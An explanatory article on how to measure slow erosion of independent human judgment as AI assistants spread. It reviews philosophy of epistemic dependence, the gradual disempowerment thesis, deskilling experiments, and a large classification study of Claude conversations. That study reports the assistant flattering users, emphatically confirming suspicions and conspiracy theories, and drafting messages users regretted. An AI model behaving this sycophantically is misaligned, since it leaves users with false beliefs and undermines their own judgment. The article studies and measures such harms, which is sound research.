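# Measuring slow erosion of independent human judgment as AI assistants spread

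## What is epistemic agency, and why compare its erosion to democratic backsliding?

Epistemic agency is the capacity of a person or group to form, test and revise beliefs by their own judgment, including judgment about whom to trust. The term comes from philosophy, where it is part of a long debate about how far people control what they believe. It now appears often in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), because AI assistants increasingly find information, weigh it and draw conclusions for people who used to do so themselves. Some researchers fear that this capacity could fade too slowly for anyone to notice. Political scientists have built methods for measuring a similar problem, the decline of democracies by small steps. Whether those methods would work for judgment depends first on what exactly would be fading.

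### What the term covers

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, uses "epistemic agency" to mean people's control over forming and revising their beliefs. Gunn and Lynch (2021), in *The Internet and Epistemic Agency*, focus on people's responsibility for their own beliefs and for what they add to the information that others rely on. For example, a doctor who records a wrong diagnosis also misleads the next doctor who reads the record.

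Many philosophers doubt that belief involves agency, since nobody can believe something at will. Simion, in *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, replies that people constantly criticise one another for bad beliefs and defend their own, which would make little sense if they had no more control over belief than over their height. She compares believing to sitting in a chair, which is a state rather than an action but is still up to the sitter. On her account, people exercise epistemic agency as long as nothing obstructs their capacity to respond to evidence, even if they use that capacity badly. A man who ignores a female expert and believes a known liar reasons terribly, but the failure is his own, unlike a prisoner's confession under torture.

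The distinction matters for AI because it can be hidden in the results. Two doctors may sign the same reports when one can't be bothered to weigh the software's output and the other no longer knows how. Coeckelbergh adds that AI may leave the basic capacity intact but make it harder to exercise, for instance by surrounding people with views they already hold. "Erosion" could therefore mean that people have lost the capacity or that it has become harder to use, and the remedies would differ.

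### Four things that look alike

A radiologist reads chest scans with software that marks suspicious spots. She lets it measure a nodule but decides for herself what the measurement means. This is cognitive offloading, the ordinary practice of handing part of a mental task to a tool, as people do when they use pen and paper for long multiplication.

Suppose that after some years she finds fewer nodules on days when the software is down. She has lost a skill through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. Experiments on AI use can test for this fairly directly by measuring her unassisted performance, meaning how well she does the task when the AI she normally uses is unavailable.

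A person who defers to a source sets aside her own reading, but she can use her judgment in deciding to do so. Suppose a radiologist sees nothing on a scan, but the software marks a spot. She orders a biopsy because the software has a better record than she does on spots of that kind.

Now the hospital installs a new scanner, and the software starts marking harmless artefacts. She keeps ordering biopsies because she has lost the ability to judge when to defer to the software. *Measuring human metacognition in GPT-assisted cognition*, a study of how people monitor their own thinking when they use AI, describes this ability as learning when to depend on AI, when to question it, and when to withdraw and think for oneself. Of the changes discussed here, losing this ability damages epistemic agency most directly.

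Skill at a task and judgment about when to rely on software for it don't always go together. A head of department who has not read a scan in ten years may follow the error rates closely and know when to overrule the software, while a young colleague who reads scans very well may approve whatever the software reports at the end of a long shift. But good judgment about the software still partly depends on skill at the task, because somebody has to discover that the software fails on a certain kind of scan, and that often requires knowing how to read scans.

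### Is dependence a loss?

Philosophers argued for depending on other people's knowledge long before today's AI assistants existed. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could not check them all in a lifetime, and he lacks the talent to check some of them. He argues that B has good reasons to believe something if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B needs evidence that A has done the necessary inquiry, but no evidence on the matter itself. Hardwig concludes that a patient should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up a little, because it would be cruder than the doctor's. Experts also depend on one another, and he cites a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.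 Linda Zagzebski goes further, holding that belief on authority follows from conscientious self-government.

On this view, a radiologist loses nothing by deferring to better software. Hardwig's reason is that when a question takes sustained inquiry to settle, someone who has done the inquiry is less likely to be mistaken than someone who has not. If the software reads a certain kind of scan more reliably than she does, following it on those scans will usually give her more accurate beliefs than she could reach alone, even though her judgment is less independent.

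Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, question whether the tool is separate from the thinker. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and uses it to look up a museum's address. The notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so they count it as part of his mind. Taking it away would lower his competence, just as removing part of his brain would. On this view, testing the radiologist with the software switched off may remove part of the system being tested. Clark and Chalmers grant that what a brain can do alone is interesting in its own right, and they count an outside resource as part of the mind only if it is reliably available. Clark later extended the argument to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he calls building hybrid thinking systems part of human nature.

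But Otto wrote his notebook himself, whereas a company writes the radiologist's software and can change it overnight. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who wrote down the wrong street and walks there. If a stranger kept the notebook, Otto would need a way to tell good entries from bad ones, and he would again have to decide whom to trust.

Critics of dependence rarely object to tools in general. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept that writing and calculation mostly reorganised human thought rather than weakening it. They argue that generative AI is new because it also explains, compares and recommends, and combines search, filtering and synthesis in a single interface, so people get less practice and fewer occasions to check. Gutoreva and colleagues also point to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output even when other evidence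 contradicts it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, written at Google, also warn of deskilling, while agreeing with Hardwig that nobody can master every subject.

Another worry is that opinions could become uniform even if no individual acts foolishly. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between rival experts and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, signs of bias, and track records. Agreement from a hundred followers who believe whatever their guru believes adds little to the guru's own word. Similarly, if a patient takes her scan to another hospital for a second opinion, but both hospitals use the same AI product and both radiologists go along with it, the second opinion gives her no independent evidence.

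Hardwig himself insists that a sound chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence, and that rational deference becomes impossible when people cannot find out who the experts are. He also thinks bias does less harm among peers, since they can test one another's arguments. The patient's trust therefore depends on radiologists who check. If they all stop checking, her trust is no longer justified, even though she has done nothing differently. Dependence seems to become a loss at about the point when neither the person nor the community they rely on can tell whether it is warranted. Biopsies can still show whether a radiologist's reading was right, but many political and moral judgments have no comparable test, which makes a track record hard to establish.

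### The gradual disempowerment thesis

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry to society as a whole. They hypothesize that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its functions, without any sudden takeover or deliberate scheme by AI systems. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, they argue, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They give more weight to these systems' dependence on human labour and thought, which is less visible but forces each system to keep people productive and reasonably willing. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them, which hints at what happens without that dependence. If AI did most of the work, the pressure to serve people would weaken across society.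 Losses of influence in one area would also spread to others, because economic power buys political influence and both shape public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as things that compete for human hosts. An idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which set a rough limit on the damage. Once AI systems can produce, select and spread ideas, an idea could flourish without benefiting people. Societies took years to grow wary of mass spam and social media propaganda, and faster change would leave less time to build up such resistance. In the milder version of the scenario, human culture thrives, but people receive their news and analysis through AI intermediaries. Kulveit and colleagues do not call this obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be less able to steer culture. People might also lose the independent judgment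 they would need to notice the other losses.

This argument rests on incentives and historical parallels. Kulveit and colleagues suggest metrics but do not measure how far the process has gone, and they concede that many of these systems lack outside reference points. The claim that dependence on human labour provides most of the protection is especially hard to test because, as they say, nobody has ever seen that dependence absent.

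### Democracies that decline by steps

Democratic backsliding is the decline of democratic institutions through a series of steps, often legal, rather than through a coup. In *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion*, Baron, Blair and colleagues (2024) report that researchers agree the changes come piecemeal. They still dispute the definition, including whether a failed attack on democracy counts. Often the head of government pushes the changes through, weakening courts and legislatures, curbing the press or removing limits on re-election.

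Turkey shows how two measures of democracy can disagree about a decline. In May 2013 large protests began against the government's urban development plans, and the state violently suppressed them. In 2016 a small faction of the military attempted a coup, and the government responded with a state of emergency and widespread arrests of opponents. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project that rates countries by combining the answers of thousands of experts in a statistical model, shows a steep fall in Turkey's rating after 2012. Only five other countries fell as far over the same period. Yet an index that the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng built from more objective facts, such as election results and term limits, stayed at about the same level from 2000 to 2020. Baron and colleagues explain that repression and a failed coup don't change term limits or the legality of parties.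 They conclude that the objective index misses much of the decline, which assumes that the experts were right.

### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

A hospital might buy software that reads scans, drop the second human reader a year later because the software duplicates that work, and then cut the hours trainees spend reading scans unaided. Like many steps in democratic backsliding, each has a sensible reason and would attract little attention. Turkey did have alarming events, but none was decisive alone. The steps also make later problems harder to correct. Radiologists who cannot read scans unaided will struggle to discover that the software has got worse, much as weakened courts and a weakened press will struggle to stop a leader's next move. In *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, Giovanola (2026) makes the stronger claim that offloading judgment is part of democratic backsliding,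 a process that "presents itself as convenience and efficiency", but the comparison can be useful even if that claim is false.

The comparison with democratic backsliding is weaker on the question of who is responsible. When a government weakens democracy by decree, researchers can date the decree and name the official who signed it. Kulveit and colleagues trace disempowerment to ordinary incentives, so a catalogue of events, which helped to explain the Turkish case, would contain much less. Some influence is deliberate, as when the propagandist in Coeckelbergh's account uses AI to target people with racist material, but Coeckelbergh thinks much of it is unintended.

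People also adopt AI willingly and benefit from it, whereas opposition politicians are arrested against their will. The radiologist may welcome the software, and her patients may live longer because of it, so a fall in independence would not by itself show harm.

The hardest problem is that nobody has agreed on what healthy epistemic agency would look like. Scholars of democracy disagree about how to define it, but they can usually assume that fairer elections and a freer press are improvements. More independent judgment is not always an improvement, because Hardwig's fully self-reliant thinker holds worse beliefs than one who defers wisely. The best amount of independence is therefore less than the maximum, and it probably varies by subject and changes as AI improves.

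### Some words for measurement

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody can observe directly, so researchers estimate it from observable signs called indicators. The quality of Turkish democracy is a latent variable, and epistemic agency would be another. Indicators include an expert's rating, a count of jailed journalists, and the radiologist's accuracy with the software off. Reliability means that repeating a test or changing the rater would give much the same result. Validity, or more exactly construct validity, is how well a measure captures the concept it is named for.

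A measure can be reliable without being valid. The radiologist might get the same score every week with the software off, but that score measures her skill at reading scans and would not flag a colleague who reads them well yet approves whatever the software suggests. A researcher could instead count how often she overrules the software, but a drop in that number could mean that she has stopped checking, or that the software has improved and she has rightly noticed. To separate the two, the researcher would have to use biopsies and later scans to sort her cases into those the software got right and those it got wrong, then see whether she follows it more often when it is right. If she follows it equally often in both groups, she is not telling good advice from bad, even if she and the software are accurate together.

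## What do experiments show about people's judgment after they use AI?

Experiments on AI and human ability mostly measure either unassisted performance or the work people produce while AI is available. Assisted work depends on the AI's quality as well as the person's ability. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experimental study of cancer diagnosis, treats only unassisted performance as a sign that someone has learned from using AI. Some researchers also ask people how confident they are or how much they think they have learned, but these self-reports can be badly wrong.

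*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes a person's unassisted capability, K, from Y, the work they produce with AI. The change in capability over a period of AI use is ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is capability before the period and K₁ is capability after it. Y can improve while ΔK is zero or negative. A randomised trial assigns people by chance to use AI or not, then compares the two groups' average results. If the AI group does worse, the other group may have improved through practice while the AI users stayed where they were, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lost ability. Most trials so far involve people learning or practising something, so they mainly show skills that didn't improve.

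### Tests taken after the AI is gone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with an AI tutor that gave hints rather than solutions, and some without AI. Grades on the practice problems were 48% higher with the chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

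A school that looked only at practice grades would have misjudged both tools. The tutor more than doubled those grades but left exam results roughly unchanged. Students who used AI, including the high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar loss after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. They ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked on fractions. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for twelve problems, with the solutions already loaded, so they could get a solution just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same three problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of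 them, against 74% in the control group, which never had AI.

The true gap is probably smaller. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. After all exclusions, 185 of 191 people remained in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the control group, so the control group had probably lost many of its weakest members. In the second trial, with 667 people, the researchers fixed this by basing exclusions on a short pretest that everyone took without AI. The gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group, or 0.20 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread). In the third trial, 201 people answered reading comprehension questions, and the AI group again did worse when working alone, at 76% against 89%, or 0.42 standard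 deviations.

Participants could skip a problem without penalty, and Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence. In the first trial, the AI group skipped 20% of the test problems and the control group skipped 11%. In the reading trial, the figures were 8% and 1%. The second trial showed a smaller difference, 10% against 7%, which could be chance. In all three, the extra skipping accounts for roughly half of the gap in problems solved, and the rest comes from problems that people tried and got wrong. So the AI users had partly stopped trying, which is different from being unable to do the task.

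How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these differences don't show that copying answers lowered their scores. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%. Since the AI can't have helped them, they were probably better at fractions from the start, though three easy pretest questions didn't show it. Similarly, the people who asked for answers may have been worse from the start.

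In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the cost of asking AI for help with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles before, during and after a period when help was available, and they asked for it more often when it cost less. People who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions from their assisted scores overestimated how they would do alone. Wu and colleagues also estimated each person's ability as a latent variable before and after the AI period, and found larger gains among people who had done more of the reasoning themselves. However, motivated people may both reason more and learn more, so even this result doesn't fully isolate the effect of the AI.

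Programmers showed a larger gap when learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had software engineers write code with a Python library they didn't know. According to Anthropic, the AI company that published the results, the 52 participants were mostly junior and had a 35-minute task, with or without an AI assistant, followed by a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The gap was widest in debugging (finding out why code fails), a skill programmers need to catch an AI's mistakes. Four people who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are too small to support strong conclusions.

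### Learners who gained

Other trials with equally sensible designs found that AI helped. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it under supervision, with or without AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterward, students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and the gain was still there when they were tested without AI a week later.

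The results may differ from those of the programming trial because the AI took over a different part of the work. In an earlier version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes attributed the gain partly to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. The AI had reduced their writing work, which the knowledge test didn't examine. The programmers' AI could write and fix code, which was close to what their quiz examined. Fan adds that within Contractor and Reyes's AI group, students who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the AI generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it, though the students chose for themselves how to use the AI.

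In a third arrangement, the person does the whole task and the AI comments on it. Fan describes a trial in which Kumar and colleagues had 968 adults practise empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. The participants improved by about one standard deviation on most of the qualities measured.

Some workers have also kept what they learned with AI. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents at a firm that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during live chats. With it, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. Occasional outages let the researchers test unassisted performance, and agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the best ones. The study covered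 only one firm and one kind of job. Tsipursky suggests that agents may have learned because they edited suggested replies and saw how customers reacted, which is feedback that a student copying a solution doesn't get, but nobody has yet tested this explanation directly.

Few of these tasks involve the judgment that worries people most, where values conflict and no answer key exists. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) comes closer. In this study, 270 secondary pupils decided how a community should respond to climate change. A third worked with an AI that asked questions and raised objections but would not decide for them, a third did the same inquiry with printed prompts, and a third had ordinary lessons. Raters scored each pupil's reasoning on worksheets before and after, and the AI group improved most. Gousopoulos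 assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils to these groups, so a good teacher or a lively class could explain some of the difference. The AI was also very different from an ordinary chatbot, so the result mainly shows what a carefully designed one might do.

### Doctors with a skill to lose

To test whether AI weakens an existing skill, researchers have to study people who already have it. In medicine, most of these studies have involved colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

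*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for colonoscopy. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth, in colonoscopies done without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. The study didn't assign anyone at random, and according to the review, a different mix of patients, the season or a longer trend could also explain the drop.

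A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% afterwards. The researchers had expected the inexperienced doctors' improvement to last, but after adjusting for differences between patients, they found that these doctors' results were about the same before and after using the software.

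The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In Norway, the odds that an experienced doctor found a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). A modest loss, with odds around 0.8 times their earlier level, would fit both results. The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors worked in centres where the software had become routine, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Three of the seven inexperienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so there is little data on their performance.

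The software may affect doctors differently if they learn with it from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with the software did better unaided afterward than trainees who had learned without it, but the study compared only six doctors.

### Saying "I don't know"

In July 2026 several news outlets reported that AI makes people much less willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026), for example, Constantin wrote that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. The figures come from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The fall in "I don't know"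 answers is from one experiment with 310 people, while the accuracy figures pool the groups from later experiments that had no money at stake. Both declines were in answers people gave with AI's help.

Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Marcoccia and colleagues picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model trained mostly on online text would probably make something up. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. More advanced models often got the answers right, except for Monica's vehicle. The researchers wanted bad advice because following good advice is usually sensible, so they would learn little about people's judgment from it. The drop in accuracy therefore can't be used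 to estimate how people do with AI in general.

The drop in "I don't know" answers is more informative, and it appeared in every experiment. Without AI and with no money at stake, people withheld an answer 17% to 44% of the time. With AI, they did so 1% to 6% of the time, even when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

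Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, since the advice was bad. But participants had no way to know that the questions were chosen to make the AI fail, and someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to trust it about the colour of a cartoon turtle. The AI users' low accuracy is harder to excuse. People without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI only 9.2%, so some AI users must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

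Small financial stakes helped a little in one experiment. When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, those with AI asked for advice less often, withheld an answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, and were right 16% of the time instead of 11%. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their judgment, not their capacity for it. That may be true during the session, but they did not test anyone after taking the AI away.

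Tsipursky describes a similar failure among 758 people doing realistic consulting work. On 18 tasks within the AI's abilities, those who used it worked faster and produced better answers. On one problem the researchers chose because the AI would get it wrong, the AI users were 19% less likely to reach the right solution than people without it. The AI users had trouble telling when to depend on it. Neither study tested whether this trouble grows as people use AI more, since each compared people with and without AI over a short period.

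### Why short trials cannot show slow erosion

Suppose that AI use lowers people's unassisted scores by one percentage point a year. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 35 points. With the same standard deviation, a trial would need about 19,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the usual 5% significance level (2 × 35² × 2.8² ÷ 1², where 2.8 combines those two requirements). After five years the difference would be five points, and about 770 people per group would be enough. But a 15-minute trial would miss this decline however many people it enrolled, because the missed practice that causes it takes years to add up.

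Multiplying a short-term loss by the number of days people use AI would not give a reliable estimate of the long-term loss. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and they acknowledge that the effect might fade within hours, or might accumulate or weaken with daily use. In a trial of 120 students that Fan reviews, Barcaui gave a surprise test after 45 days and found that the chatbot users still scored 11 percentage points lower than the other students. That test followed a single stretch of study, so it doesn't measure the effect of repeated use.

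Longer records from schools suggest that the time scale matters a great deal. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months, comparing those who had started using AI with those who had not yet started. AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut the time spent on homework by 30%. Scores in monthly closed-book exams, which measure unassisted performance, fell by 20% within six months. In the entrance exams for high school and college, the full loss of 18% to 24% appeared only after about two years. According to the news site PPC Land, the researchers explain this delay by noting that entrance exams cover several years of material, so a pupil who has just started using AI still benefits from what he learned before.

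Teachers in the county could easily have missed the decline because each subject teacher saw only one subject. According to PPC Land, pupils who didn't use AI almost never had a drop of that size across all subjects, but about 4% of their monthly results in any single subject showed one. The county's average exam score was 3.4% lower because of AI over the first two school years, and 9.9% lower by June 2025, when about 80% of pupils had adopted it.

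The drop in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, several times the effect in most of the trials. Pupils chose when to start using AI and reported the date from memory or from their apps. Before they started, their scores had risen and fallen with other pupils' scores, which is evidence that they weren't already falling behind. But a pupil who lost interest in school and took up AI in the same month would look the same in the data as one whom AI had harmed. The loss measured after five months also shrank over time, from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025, so a straight-line extrapolation from the early results would have overestimated the harm.

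Fan reports a similar divergence on an online learning platform after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised ones. The education think tank FutureEd notes that this research doesn't settle how much students are using AI for schoolwork.

These results can't be generalized to a whole society. Trial participants are mostly students and people paid to take online studies, and trials need a comparison group without AI, which disappears as AI spreads. Society also changes as schools rewrite their exams and colleagues who used to catch mistakes start consulting the same assistant. Fan concludes that no existing finding supports a claim about the whole population in either direction.

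### What AI-free test days would add

A panel study, which tests the same people repeatedly over years, could measure the decline itself. Fan proposes one for students that would link records of their chatbot use, with their consent, to tests without AI. The students would take one test soon after learning the material, one after a delay, and one with unfamiliar problems. The panel would need thousands of students to detect effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. None of the research Fan reviewed had linked, on a meaningful scale, people's use of general-purpose assistants to their own later performance without AI.

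The same idea could work in a hospital or an office if people agreed to work without AI on certain days. The tasks on those days would have to match the ordinary ones, a lesson Fan drew from data on 181 university students. The students scored much higher on assignments with AI than in supervised exams, but the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so AI might have had little to do with the gap.

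Researchers would also have to record assisted and unassisted scores separately, because the gap between them can widen even if people's own judgment hasn't declined. Suppose a radiologist reads 90% of scans correctly with software and 80% without it. If the figures are 95% and 80% two years later, the gap has widened only because the software has improved. If they are 95% and 75%, she has got worse. A hospital that tracked only assisted work would see the same improvement in both cases.

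A single test day could also mislead. Someone used to AI help may do badly on the first day without it and recover by the third, which would suggest a lost habit more than a lost skill, so the test should sometimes last several days. On other days, researchers could leave the AI on and insert mistakes into cases where they know the correct answer, to see whether people still notice when not to trust it. With real patients, a second reader would have to catch whatever the first one missed.

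The panel would still need a comparison group. Researchers can't realistically forbid thousands of people to use AI for five years, but Fan suggests that they could randomly encourage some people to use it, or give some of them an assistant that offers hints by default. If the two groups then used AI differently, differences in their later unassisted scores would be evidence that the way they used AI affected their judgment. The test days also give people practice. A radiologist who reads scans alone every month for a study may keep a skill that her colleagues are losing, so some members of the panel should take the test only once every year or two.

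## What measures of AI's effect on human judgment already exist?

Until someone runs such a panel, anyone tracking AI's effect on judgment has to use instruments built for related purposes. Some researchers classify conversations between people and chatbots, some work out who can decide the outcome of a vote, and others propose statistics for whole economies and cultures. Hardly any of these instruments test a person's judgment directly.

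### A million and a half conversations

The most detailed evidence from everyday use comes from chat records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest. Or she might know what she thinks but, short of time, let the AI write a public comment that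 misstates her view.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for distortion, in three forms:

- Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance because the AI confirms a conspiracy theory.
- Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgments to the AI, for instance by asking whether she is a good person.
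- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values, such as what to write to her partner.

They also rate four "amplifying factors", which do no harm in themselves but might make distortion more likely. These are authority projection (treating the AI as a superior), emotional attachment, reliance and dependency (needing the AI to get through the day), and vulnerability, such as a personal crisis or isolation.

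Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first discarded conversations with little relevance to the question, such as routine technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample, which the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the seven scales. On the action scale, a user who regularly asks "what should I do" about significant matters counts as moderate, and one who hands over many decisions in several areas of life counts as severe. Where the potential for harm was at least moderate, Opus also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as regret. It then described the behaviour in each conversation, an algorithm grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group, so that nobody had to read private chats.

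Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. The severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

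Claude distorted reality mainly by flattering users and seldom by inventing facts. Typically a user brought a suspicion, Claude confirmed it emphatically, and the user built on that. In the action category, Claude often wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives. Some users later said they regretted sending one because it didn't sound like them. Opus flagged signs of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018% of conversations and signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. The true figures are probably higher, since users who regret a message have no particular reason to tell the chatbot.

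Sharma and colleagues say they measure outcomes rather than capacities. Under their definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS device has lost a skill but is not disempowered, while the person whose rushed comment misstated her view is disempowered even though her judgment is sound. So a radiologist who has Claude write a painful letter to her ex-husband may score on the action scale, but the data would not show that her colleague can no longer read scans unaided. The reliance scale comes closest to measuring epistemic agency, but the researchers did not follow users from one conversation to the next, and a single conversation can't show whether someone is having a bad week or has changed lastingly. The results also cover only Claude. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts so that other companies can repeat the analysis, but outsiders would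 need the companies' data.

### How good are the ratings?

To check the ratings, one person scored 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 human ratings. Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the human in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. Sharma and colleagues give the second figure in the main text, as "over 95%", and give the first only in an appendix.

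The second figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". If a quarter of the human ratings were severe, this program would score 75%, and if a tenth were, it would score 90%. The exact matches are more informative. Opus missed the human's level in 90 of the 350 ratings, although it was off by two or more levels in only 13.

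Errors of one level matter a good deal for the headline result. A rate of 0.076% means about 1,140 conversations. If half of them belonged under "moderate", the true rate would be half the published one, yet all of those mistakes would count as successes in the 96% figure. The check can't rule this out because the researchers deliberately weighted the 50-conversation sample toward severe cases, leaving few milder ones to show how often Opus overrates them. Even 50 milder conversations rated without a mistake would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. An error rate of only 1% among the 110,233 conversations that passed the first filter could produce nearly all the severe ratings.

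Other errors push the estimate down. When Sharma and colleagues tested the first filter on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that the full ratings would have marked as moderate or severe on one of the three kinds of distortion. There was also only one human rater, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed. The 0.076% is best treated as a rough order of magnitude, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their rates as precise. The difference between relationships and software is large enough that errors of this size probably wouldn't eliminate it.

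### A rise with several explanations

The trend matters more than the level for slow erosion, and a classifier that makes the same mistakes every month can still reveal a trend. Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary conversations. They sampled more than 500,000 from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

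People did begin to discuss riskier subjects, but the share also rose within those subjects, so the change in subjects can't fully explain the rise. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it happened over several months, and a change caused only by the new models should have been immediate. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

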